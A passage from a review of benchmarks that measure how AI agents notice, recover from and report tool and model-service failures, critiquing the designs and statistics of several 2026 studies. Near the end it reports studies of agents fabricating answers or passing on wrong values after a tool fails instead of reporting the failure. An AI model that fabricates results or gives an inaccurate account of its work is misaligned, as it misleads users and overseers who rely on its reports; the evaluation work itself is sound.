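**A single expected end state.** This objection is stronger than the other two, because an outage can make several outcomes reasonable. The shop's agent might use another refund tool, wait and try again, or tell the customer that the refund will be delayed. A designer who plans the failure can list the acceptable outcomes beforehand, and Zhu and colleagues already recommend that a benchmark accept every state that a successful agent could reach. The agent's final message needs grading too. This takes more work than specifying one correct database state, but it is possible.

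Long tasks are expensive to run even when nothing fails. Jimenez and colleagues created a 300-task version of SWE-bench partly because running all 2,294 tasks took so much time and money. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one leaderboard run of Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Adding three versions of every task, each with a different failure, would bring the total to about 26 billion if the runs were equally long.

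Cost is a good reason not to add failures to every task in a large benchmark, but recovery tests can be much smaller. Sethi and colleagues use one tool per task and at most eight turns, and *ToolMisuseBench* runs entirely offline. However, a short task may not show how an agent copes with a failure after hours of work.

The last difficulty is that the agent may never call the broken tool. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of benchmark software, found defects in two tools in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. None of the benchmark's reference solutions used either tool in a way that triggered its defect, so an agent that followed them would get full marks without anyone noticing the defects.

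Random failures leave a similar gap. In a side experiment, *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects each tool call with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, an agent that makes ten calls has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of meeting no failure. Gaia2 also departs from the usual practice of keeping tools working by making them fail at random.

Sethi and colleagues solve the exposure problem by forcing the agent to call the broken tool on its first turn. This works well for studying what an agent reports after a failure, but it is less suitable for longer tasks, where avoiding an unreliable tool may be part of good recovery. For those tasks, testers can let the agent choose which tools to use. They can then report the runs in which it encountered the failure separately from the rest.

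## Stress tests that make tools fail at random

The simplest way to add failures to a benchmark is to give every tool call some chance of failing. Testers don't have to study the tasks first, and they can raise or lower the chance. Four recent studies use versions of this method, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one study, most agents lose almost none of their score, while in another they lose 60% of it. The results probably differ mainly because failures last longer in some studies than in others.

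### Failures that clear on the next try

Gupta tested agents on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, such as booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris. A program checked the final state of the calendar, bookings or orders.

At the tested setting, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. Of these failures, 25% are timeouts, 25% are rate limits, and the rest are altered replies with incomplete data (20%), a changed data format (15%) or stale data (15%). The software draws at random for each call, so repeating a failed call has an 82.5% chance of getting a normal reply. Gupta also defined a heavier setting that includes suspended accounts, but did not run it.

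The agents used either ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, or Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its own mistakes. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 explicit failures they met (80.9%), and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retry logic explains the gap, but it could also be due to chance, since a standard test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.13.

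The results for separate types of failure call for the same caution, because each setting had only 80 runs. Agents passed 79 runs (98.75%) with timeouts alone, 78 (97.5%) with incomplete replies alone, 77 (96.25%) with the full mix and 75 (93.75%) with rate limits alone. Gupta concludes from these results that rate limits do the most damage.

The tasks were also short, averaging two to five tool calls depending on the domain. A run with four calls has a 46% chance of having no failures (0.825⁴), so many of the passing runs probably had nothing to recover from.

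### A score near the ceiling

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They define fault robustness as follows:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with injected failures ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

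An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, the ratio of the second figure to the first. The formula caps this ratio at 1, so an agent whose accuracy happens to rise from 76% to 80% scores 1.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95, including eight that score 1.00. The other three score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81. The ratio does not depend on how accurate the agent is, and the least accurate agent, which solves only 16.7% of its tasks, also scores 1.00. The dashboard's summary is that "agents handle genuine technical failures gracefully".

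That conclusion is too strong, because the injector does most of the recovering. The nominal failure rate is 20% per call, but the published pseudocode works like this:

1. With probability 0.2, the injector selects the call for a failure.
2. It then makes up to three recovery attempts of its own, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and short pauses after unsuccessful ones.
3. If an attempt succeeds, the agent receives the normal reply. The agent receives an error or a damaged reply only if all three attempts fail.

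The chance that a failure reaches the agent is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2.1% of calls. The accompanying description attributes the retries to the agent, but in the pseudocode they happen inside the code around the tool, where the model can't see them. If the real software follows the pseudocode, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 65% chance of seeing no failure. After a failure the agent does see, its next call gets a new random draw.

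The high scores show that automatic retries can hide brief failures very well, but we can learn little from them about what a model does once it receives an error. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests cover only a limited range of the disruptions agents meet in deployment.

### Failures mixed with other noise

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. In the 160 scenarios of its noise setting, tool calls fail at random, with a default probability of 0.1. The tools' signatures, which specify how to call them, also change, and irrelevant events occur, such as incoming spam. A run can last up to 200 steps, so agents have many more chances to meet a failure than in ReliabilityBench.

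GPT-5 had the highest score under noise, at 35.4%, and most models scored below 20%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current agents. They don't show poor recovery either, because the scenarios are hard without noise. Froger and colleagues varied the noise level for one model, Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Noise level | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| Low | 35.0% |
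| Default | 23.8% |
| High | 8.1% |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of solved scenarios out of 160 (50, 56, 38 and 13), which suggests one run per scenario at each level. If so, the rise at low noise could easily be due to chance. The loss at the default level is also uncertain, because the same model solved 27.7% of scenarios under default noise in the main test, which ran each scenario three times. The drop at high noise is too large to be due to chance. But the higher levels increase both tool errors and irrelevant events, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

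The scoring also penalises careless retries. A checker compares the agent's state-changing actions with an annotated solution, and the number of uses of each tool must match, so an agent that sends the same message twice fails.

### One failure that breaks every tool

Iannillo and colleagues drew their failures from the mix found in GitHub reports, where 91.3% are permanent. They ran every combination of 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions three times, for 1,350 runs. The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, open models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each task used the tools of a single MCP server.

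The three conditions were no injector, an idle injector that passed everything through, and an active injector. The idle injector did not significantly change the scores, so the researchers used it as the clean run. GPT-4o mini graded each completed run five times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the median. A run that timed out or crashed got 0.

When tools failed, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Agents mostly kept going and delivered worse answers, so crashes and timeouts explain little of the drop. At least 88% of runs finished in every combination of model and framework. Among tasks that finished both with and without failures, the score still fell by 57%.

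The injector randomly picks a failure at the first tool call of a run. If the failure is permanent, it also affects every later call to every tool. Permanent error messages and permanent silence together make up 72.6% of the mix, and in those runs no tool ever gives a usable reply, so neither retrying nor switching tools helps. The agent can only report the problem or answer from memory.

The grader gives little credit for reporting the problem. In one run, an agent told the user it couldn't search the map, offered to try another approach, and scored 0. In another, an agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3.

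A rough calculation shows how much this affects the result. An agent that honestly reported every total failure, scored 0 for it, and kept its usual 8.08 in all other runs would average about 2.2 (0.274 × 8.08), which is lower than the real agents' 3.23. So the 60% drop reflects how much the tasks depended on working tools and is a poor measure of how well the agents recovered.

The agents' reasoning did show signs of poor recovery. After an error, the models typically guessed that they had used the wrong arguments and tried again with small changes. In the reasoning examined, they never distinguished a permanent failure from a brief one. In 38 runs, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in the worst case it retried 12 times.

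In 55 of the 450 runs with the active injector (12.2%), no failure occurred, either because the agent never called a tool or because an intermittent failure never fired. The average score was 6.93 in those runs and 2.72 in the rest. Among the rest, the number of failures made no clear difference to the score, which would be expected if the first failure had already made the task impossible.

### Model size and framework

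The experiment found no clear difference between the 120B and 20B models in how well they withstood failures. For each run, Iannillo and colleagues divided the score with failures by the score without them. The estimated difference between the models in this ratio was −0.009 (p = 0.96), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. They write that the data cannot exclude "a modest effect in either direction", but the interval also leaves room for a very large effect, because the average score with failures was only 40% of the average without them.

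The larger model finished fewer runs than the smaller one when tools failed (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of this gap existed even without failures. The two models come from the same family and scored almost equally on runs without failures (8.37 and 8.13). The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference between them.

The evidence on frameworks is a little stronger. The three frameworks were LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents, and the planner that comes with MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the method for generating tasks. LangChain agents lost the least. The MCP-Bench planner lost 0.93 points more than they did (p = 0.048), and the OpenAI agents lost 0.84 points more (p = 0.074). The researchers did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons, and they call the effect suggestive.

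The frameworks also responded differently to a failed call. The MCP-Bench planner moved to another tool 68% of the time, while the OpenAI and LangChain agents most often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer (49% and 44%). Switching tools often helps in real use, but in this test a permanent failure affected every tool. Because the planner kept calling tools, it also met more failures, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI. A test in which only one tool breaks might rank the frameworks differently.

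### What retries can and can't fix

Suppose a task needs 20 tool calls, and each call fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the agent or its framework tries each call up to three times, a call never succeeds only when all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that this happens to any of the 20 calls is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A simple retry rule therefore removes nearly all of the risk without requiring the model to interpret the failure.

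This works because each try fails independently of the others. During an outage, the tries fail together. If the first try has a 10% chance of failing and each retry after a failure fails with probability r, the chance that all three tries fail is 0.1 × r². The table changes only r.

| Chance that a retry also fails (r) | Calls that never succeed | 20-call tasks with at least one such call |
|---|---|---|
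| 10% (independent failures) | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 82% |
| 100% (outage outlasts all tries) | 10% | 88% |

The same 10% failure rate can therefore be almost harmless or ruin most tasks. Trying three times within a second won't help during a one-minute outage, but longer pauses between tries will if they outlast the outage.

The calculation still assumes that the 20 calls fail independently. A real outage would often hit several calls in the same task, so fewer tasks would be affected, but each would have more failed calls. The calculation also assumes that repeating a call is safe, which is not true of the $83 refund that timed out. It applies only to explicit failures, because an agent that doesn't notice a wrong reply has no reason to try again.

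### How far this explains the conflict

The designs line up with the calculation fairly well:

| Study | Chance of failure | Usual duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 20% per call, about 2.1% after automatic retries | One call | 12 of 15 agents keep at least 95% of their accuracy |
| Gupta | 17.5% per call | One call | 96.25% of runs pass with the full mix |
| Froger and colleagues | 10% per call by default, plus other noise | Probably one call | Claude 4 Sonnet falls from 31.2% to 23.8% |
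| Iannillo and colleagues | One draw at the first call, 91.3% permanent | Whole run | Average score falls from 8.08 to 3.23 |

The studies also used different models. Iannillo and colleagues tested only two open models, while Rabanser and colleagues included some of the strongest models available in mid-2026. This difference is unlikely to be the main cause, because the weakest agents on the Princeton dashboard score as high on fault robustness as the best ones, and Gupta got high pass rates from the much older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

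Differences between tasks probably matter more. When a website fails during a GAIA question, the agent can often find the answer on another site, but each MCP task offered only one server. Some MCP tasks also needed live data that no model could have memorised. Scores on a task about video game trends fell by 97%, compared with 19% for unit conversion.

All four studies score agents mainly on whether they finish the task, with little or no credit for honestly reporting a failure. This hardly matters when failures clear quickly, since a good agent can still finish, but it determines most of the result when the tools stay down.

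None of the four studies changed only the duration of the failures. The injector that Iannillo and colleagues built could do this, but transient and intermittent failures produced just 9 of the 1,905 failures in their experiment. Repeating the same tasks with only transient failures would directly test the explanation given here. If scores stayed close to 8, duration would be the main cause. If they fell to 4 or 5, these agents would have a more basic problem with errors.

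### When the model service fails

AgentChaos, a software package that Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues released in 2026, breaks the connection to the model, whereas the tests above all break tools. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between cooperating agents, describes its method as modifying the model service's replies. AgentChaos does this in the web traffic, so testers don't have to change the agent's code.

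When a model call fails, the agent has no model available to decide what to do next, as it would after a failed tool call. The framework has to retry, switch to another model or stop, so making model calls fail mainly tests the framework's code. At the 2% error rate that Datadog measured for model calls in March 2026, a run with 20 model calls would hit at least one error 33% of the time if errors were independent.

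Damaged replies are harder to handle than errors. Suppose the shop's agent has issued the refund, and the model's next reply should contain a short remark and a call to file the warehouse ticket. If the reply breaks off after the remark, the framework receives only text, without a tool call. The OpenAI and LangChain frameworks in the MCP experiment treat such a message as the final answer, so the run could end normally without filing the ticket or reporting an error.

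AgentChaos lowered success rates by up to about 50 percentage points across 65 fault configurations, five agent systems and four models. This is a worst case, so it isn't comparable with the averages from the tool experiments. Truncated and empty replies did more damage than the most severe faults because their effects spread unnoticed. Truncation was also very hard to diagnose afterwards, with an accuracy of 4.3%.

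AgentChaos also offers some support for the two main explanations in this section. An agent system's design determined how robust it was, and the systems ranked in the same order with every model. But persistent faults overrode the advantages of the better designs.

Benchmarks usually hide this kind of failure too. When a model service was down or limited their requests, Froger and colleagues paused the simulated clock so that the delay didn't make the agent miss deadlines.

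## Experiments that plan the failure and the way around it

When failures are random, whether an agent's response works depends partly on luck. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the failure happens to clear on the next call, and one that retries sensibly looks bad if it doesn't. *Bench2Robust* (2026) criticizes random failures for this reason and instead sets in advance whether a failed call will work on a retry, can only be worked around with an equivalent tool, or can't be worked around at all.

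Some earlier tests already guaranteed a way around the failure. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents more than four thousand functions to search and made some suddenly unavailable, but kept every task solvable. The agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans, though ideally the failures would not have affected their scores. *CostBench* (2025) also schedules its disruptions. If the best route is eight steps long and the test plans two disruptions, the first comes at step four. The software then works out the new best route and uses its length to time the second disruption.

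A low score is hard to interpret without such a guarantee. The published results of *ToolMisuseBench*, for example, cover only three rule-based programs and no language models. All three scored zero on tasks with rate limits or authorisation failures, which could mean that the programs were too simple or that the tasks were impossible.

### How ToolMaze builds a task

ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, lists every valid route through a task before any agent attempts it. Its 270 tools are simulations that look up fixed answers, so they don't depend on outside services. Some fetch information, such as a stock price, some transform it, like a currency converter, and some take an action, such as sending an email.

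ToolMaze starts each task by having a language model pick tools and join them into a graph. Each node is a tool call, and each arrow means that one call needs another's output. Software then works out which tools or sequences can replace one another and lists all the routes. After that, a model writes the user's request, for example to check Apple's share price for somebody whose account is in euros. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and ToolMaze keeps the task only if the two graphs match.

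The tasks come in four levels, with 100 tasks each:

| Level | Way around a broken tool | Average calls | Average number of valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | Replace one step with another tool, or with several | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | Replace a whole sequence of tools with a different sequence | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Two or more such choices in the same task | 11.0 | 6 |

Each of the 400 base tasks has five versions, for 2,000 instances in total. One version has no failures, and the other four each have a different combination of explicit or silent failure and transient or permanent failure.

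The explicit failures are ordinary error messages. A transient failure might return code 503 or 429, while a permanent one might return 403 or a notice that the tool no longer exists. These messages make transient and permanent failures easier to tell apart than they often are in real use.

To simulate a silent failure, a language model writes a corrupted reply whose error must be recognizable by common sense alone. For example, a price might be minus $50, or a request for Beijing's weather might return Tokyo's. The shop's truncated order would be a harder test, because a list containing one kettle looks normal.

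ToolMaze also ensures that an agent can't avoid the failure by happening to choose the working tool. If a task can use either of two weather services, the one the agent calls first fails and the other keeps working. A transient failure affects only the first call to the chosen tool, while a permanent one affects every call to it.

### Scoring success, recovery and wasted calls

ToolMaze's success rate is the share of all runs that end correctly, whether the agent finishes the task or rightly stops.

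The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent encountered the failure. It is the share of those runs in which the agent retried a transient failure, took another valid route, or stopped because no route was left. An agent can recover and still fail the task later. With a warning in its prompt, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered from 82% of transient explicit failures at level C4 but completed only 48% of the tasks. It completed 51% when nothing failed, so the failures were not the main reason it left tasks unfinished.

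Recovery cost measures wasted calls, counted from the first faulty reply:

recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed ÷ calls used), or 1 if the run fails

If an agent finishes in 10 calls where 4 would do, the share of unnecessary calls is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If it finishes in 4, the share is 0.

ToolMaze's average for this cost is flawed because it counts runs in which the agent never met the failure as 0. A model that often gets lost before reaching the broken tool therefore looks efficient. For permanent explicit failures at level C2, the average cost is 0.24 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.28 for GLM-5.1, both open models. But the published recovery rates imply that Qwen met the failure in about 60 of 100 runs and GLM in about 94. Averaging over only those runs gives about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.30 for GLM, which reverses their order.

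### Which failures agents recover from

*When Tools Fail* tested nine models from 2026. With a warning in the prompt, their mean recovery rates were:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents' recovery rate averages 37 percentage points lower for silent failures than for explicit ones. The gap is 54 points for transient failures and 21 for permanent ones, where recovery from explicit failures is already poor. Recovery from silent failures is low even though the benchmark's corrupted replies are supposed to be obvious. Many corrupted replies from real tools are harder to spot, so agents may do even worse outside the benchmark.

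The results also come close to the experiment missing from the random-failure studies, in which only the duration of the failure changes. At levels C2 to C4, where another route always exists, DeepSeek V4 Pro with no warning in its prompt completed 66% of tasks when nothing failed, 66% when there were transient explicit failures and 45% when there were permanent ones. The error messages also differed, but this is good evidence that permanent failures do much more damage than transient ones, even when there is a way around them.

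How hard it is to work around a failure depends on what the agent has to replace. With permanent explicit failures, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 68% at C2 to 38% at C3, and GLM-5.1's fell from 67% to 28%. When nothing failed, each model did about equally well at both levels. Tasks at both levels have two routes on average, so the number of routes can't explain the drop. At C3, an agent may have to abandon a half-finished sequence and start another, which is probably harder than swapping one tool for another.

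### What a warning changes

The standard prompt tells agents to complete every part of the request and never to report a step they didn't carry out. It doesn't mention broken tools. The alternative prompt warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, asks the agent to check whether results make sense, and points out that different tools may do the same job. It also tells the agent to stop and report if no available approach works.

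| Model | Success without failures | Average success with failures, no warning | Average success with failures and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |

The warning raised Claude's success rate from 49.0% to 75.5% with transient explicit failures, close to its rate when nothing failed. Claude only had to try again in those runs, which it evidently could do but often didn't without the warning. With transient silent failures, the warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 27.8%, so most of those runs still failed.

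Part of the improvement comes from telling agents that they may stop. This shows up clearly with permanent explicit failures, where stopping is correct at C1 but switching routes is correct at the other levels:

| Model | C1: stop and report | C2 to C4: take another route |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% → 60% | 37% → 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5% → 39% | 45% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% → 21% | 34% → 46% |
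| GLM-5.1 | 3% → 16% | 42% → 44% |

Each cell gives the success rate without the warning, then with it. All of Gemini's gain on these failures came from tasks where the correct response was to stop, which the warning spells out. Of the four models, only Claude also became much better at finding another route. A low C1 score under the standard prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a dead end, since that prompt stresses finishing everything.

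Only the runs with failures included the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether it does harm when all tools work. It might make an agent so cautious that it rejects good data or stops too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank first and second overall, but they also helped generate the tasks, which may have given them an advantage.

A general warning does little against silent failures at the harder levels, and later work has tried more specific remedies. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested attaching notes to suspicious results, using 80 tasks with such failures. Woo and colleagues report that success rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

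### Does recovery improve more slowly as models grow?

*When Tools Fail* concludes that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion. This figure is the ratio of the slopes of two lines fitted to results from six open models. For each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the line for success without failures rises by 17.85 percentage points and the line for the recovery rate rises by 4.88 points.

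Six models are very few for such a fit, and they come from four developers, so size is mixed up with differences in training. Qwen3.5-397B has about 11 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, which is in the same series. The fitted line predicts that this increase in size would raise the success rate without failures by about 19 points, but the actual gain was 0.5 points in one set of runs and 6.5 in another. The two models' average recovery rates were almost identical without the warning (29.5% and 29.6%) and differed by about 3 points with it. Most of the upward trend therefore seems to come from differences between model families.

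The two slopes also describe measures that differ in how clearly they separate models. Without failures, the six models succeed on between 38% and 76% of tasks, a range where differences are easy to see. The recovery rate averages four failure types, and scores on most of them are near the top or bottom of the scale, so a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in the average. With the warning, five of the six models recover from at least 75% of transient explicit failures, and five recover from fewer than 20% of silent ones.

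The evidence better supports the weaker claim that skill at ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate when no tools failed, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it by 9 points when tools failed and the warning was absent. It remains unclear whether size itself helps. The MCP experiment found no clear difference between its two model sizes, but it was too imprecise to settle the question. The figure of 3.66 shouldn't be used to predict how larger models will behave.

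### Hints or more time

ToolMaze warns agents before they start, while *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent learns what was wrong with its tools after it has failed. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, contains 1,106 tasks with simulated tools, each with a single correct answer. Every task includes one of five problems, called hazards, and a program checks that at least one way to reach the answer still works.

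| Hazard | What goes wrong | Mean accuracy of twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected form, for example with added units | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | 42% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools give incomplete or inconsistent evidence | 32% |
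| Invocation error | Software between agent and tool drops or changes part of the request | 26% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.0%. After the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and gave up in fewer than 12%. How often a model retried was a poor guide to how well it did. Doubao and GPT-4o both retried often, but GPT-4o solved only 35.9% of tasks. Retrying helps after a timeout but not when the request loses the same argument every time.

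Tian and colleagues compared hints with extra time, using five models and 200 of the tasks. The hazards lowered accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 points compared with working tools. An agent that failed got either a hint about the current problem or ten more rounds without a hint. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, and the hints raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds.

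Tian and colleagues conclude that agents' main difficulty is diagnosing the problem, and that they can often recover once they know what it is. This is plausible and fits ToolMaze's results on silent failures, but the comparison is somewhat biased against the extra rounds. Under the published prompt, agents without hints may retry each failed tool only once. If that rule also applied during the extra rounds, agents couldn't use the added time to retry a tool repeatedly.

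The hints may also include part of the repair along with the diagnosis. Other prompts in the benchmark refer to inputs that a hint requires or values that a hint says to convert, so the gain from diagnosis alone is probably smaller than the headline result. In addition, both groups got a second chance because the test had marked their answer wrong, a signal that an agent at work usually lacks. A developer can put a general warning in every prompt, but can write a specific hint only once the fault is known.

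### Computing the best plan in advance

*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a plan before anything goes wrong. Its 5,040 tasks use 30 simulated tools with a base success rate of 80% per call. Failures include timeouts, invalid inputs and calculation errors. They are random, as in the stress tests, but the researchers know the probabilities and can work out from them which plan should do best.

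They do this with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance of each result and a reward for progress. An algorithm then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward. Suppose an agent can get an exchange rate from one tool, or by combining the results of two others. If every call works 80% of the time and there is no time to retry, the best plan uses the single tool, because both calls in the pair succeed only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

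Ao and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3, with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Average success |
|---|---|
| Task only | 51.4% |
| Task with an instruction to reason step by step | 50.8% |
| Task with the computed plan | 62.1% |
| Task with a deliberately flawed plan | 54.3% |

Asking the models to reason made no difference on average, while giving them the computed plan added almost 11 points. Even with a flawed plan, with steps missing or in the wrong order, they did slightly better on average than with no plan. The effect of the flaws varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini fell from 67.7% with the computed plan to 62.2% with a flawed one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%.

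Success with the computed plan is surprisingly low. Suppose a task needs five successful calls, the agent can make ten, and each call independently works 80% of the time. An agent that simply repeats failed calls will finish 99.4% of the time. Some ResiliBench tasks are more complex, and repeating an invalid input won't help. Even so, the calculation suggests that much of the 38% failure rate comes from trouble following the plan or using the tools correctly, rather than from bad luck with the tools.

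## Experiments that separate noticing, recovering and reporting

An agent that doesn't produce the right result may have missed a failure, or noticed it and found no way around it. It may then tell the user the truth or make something up. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, although they need different fixes. Two experiments from late 2026 measure the steps separately. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) records whether agents notice a failure and whether they still reach the goal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) checks whether the final answer is true.

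### One failure per run

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools are simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking site. In a typical task, the user makes five requests in turn. There were five conditions:

- The tool returns a timeout error.
- The tool is missing, and the agent gets a message that it is unavailable.
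- The tool rejects an argument as unknown, as if somebody had renamed a parameter.
- The call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type. For example, a number is off by 20% to 60%, or a list lacks an item.
- Nothing fails.

Six models attempted every task twice in each condition, for 1,440 runs. Another 480 runs tested an extra instruction on two of the models. Each failure occurred once, usually early in the task. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the agent never made the affected call, leaving 1,310 runs with a failure and 384 clean runs.

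A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. It received one call, the result and the agent's next message, but no information about whether the failure was planned. Its labels matched Kraishan's own on 85.9% of 92 runs (Cohen's kappa 0.69). An agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counts as not having noticed.

| What the call returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
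|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Wrong value, no error | 374 | 58.8% |
| Normal result in a clean run | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents reported problems with 26.8% of the results that were fine, so some of the 58.8% reported for silent failures probably had nothing to do with the planned failure. If unrelated complaints are equally common in every condition, agents noticed about 44% of the silent failures ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)) and 88% of the explicit ones.

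The rates for the three explicit failures were almost identical, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although each calls for a different response. Agents apparently react to the error message itself. Timing doesn't explain the gap between explicit failures and wrong values, because timeouts and wrong values both typically occurred at the second step. This result is consistent with ToolMaze, which found a gap of 37 percentage points between recovery from explicit and silent failures.

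However, the 58.8% reflects more than carelessness. The reply may give no sign that a share price is 20% too high, so even a careful agent would need a second source to detect the error.

### When two clean runs disagree

Kraishan counts a run as recovered if the simulated services end in exactly the same state as in a clean run of the same task by the same model. A model that can't do a task even with working tools therefore doesn't lose points for failing to recover. But models make different choices from run to run, and two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 41.7% to 84.4% depending on the model. Even a harmless failure would therefore produce a "recovery rate" of about 63%.

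| Condition | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Wrong value, no error | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.5 |

Clean runs and runs with one timeout differ by 3.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Without the clean runs in the first row, a reader might conclude that one timeout ruins 40% of runs. The experiment could still miss a moderate loss from timeouts, because the 95% confidence interval for the clean runs alone extends from 53.1% to 73.2%.

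The drop for a missing tool is too large to be noise, but it is harder to interpret. Kraishan writes that calls after the failure behave normally, but also that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. If the tool stays missing, some tasks may be impossible to finish, because Kraishan chose the tool from the benchmark's own solution to the task. In that case, 39.9% partly measures how often a task could be finished without that tool.

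Comparing end states also misses wrong values that the agent only reports. Suppose the shop's customer asks what the kettle cost, and the order lookup returns $62 instead of $48. If the agent passes on the wrong price, the database ends up the same as after a clean run, and the run counts as recovered. The end state changes only if the agent then refunds $62. This explains how agents could miss 41% of the wrong values while their end states hardly got worse.

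Noticing a failure may help agents recover, but the overall recovery rates hide any benefit. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed the failure and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These rates combine all types of failure, and wrong values are both the hardest type to notice and one of the least damaging to the end state. Among runs with the same type of failure, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. The ratio fell to 1.29 (p = 0.098) after Kraishan also adjusted for the model, so part of the benefit may reflect that some models are better at both noticing and recovering.

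After a failure, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the failure. Few of these agents were stuck in a loop, because they nearly always changed the arguments between calls. Exact repeats occurred in under 2% of runs. Some tasks may also require several calls to one tool, and there is no comparable count for runs without a failure.

### Asking agents to check each result

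In the extra 480 runs, Kraishan added a line to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt asking it to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Noticing rose by 2.5 points with thinking mode on and 0.6 points with it off, but neither change was statistically significant. The noticing rate for silent failures fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

ToolMaze's warning did help Claude Sonnet 4.6 with transient silent failures, but it was more specific about what could go wrong, and ToolMaze's corrupted replies are easier to recognise. The extra line in Kraishan's test may also have added less because the standard prompt already told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly. The null result covers one instruction and one model family, so it doesn't show that prompts can't help.

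### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues built a testbed called RetryRealistic, in which agents work with real files, databases and a local web server. For example, if an agent doesn't have permission to open a file, the operating system blocks it. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and a second route to it. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task.

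There were nine types of failure, and four models attempted each task three times with every type that suited it, for 2,100 runs with a planned failure. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six types lasted for the whole run. In 118 runs the agent never made the affected call, but Kaynar and colleagues kept these runs in the results.

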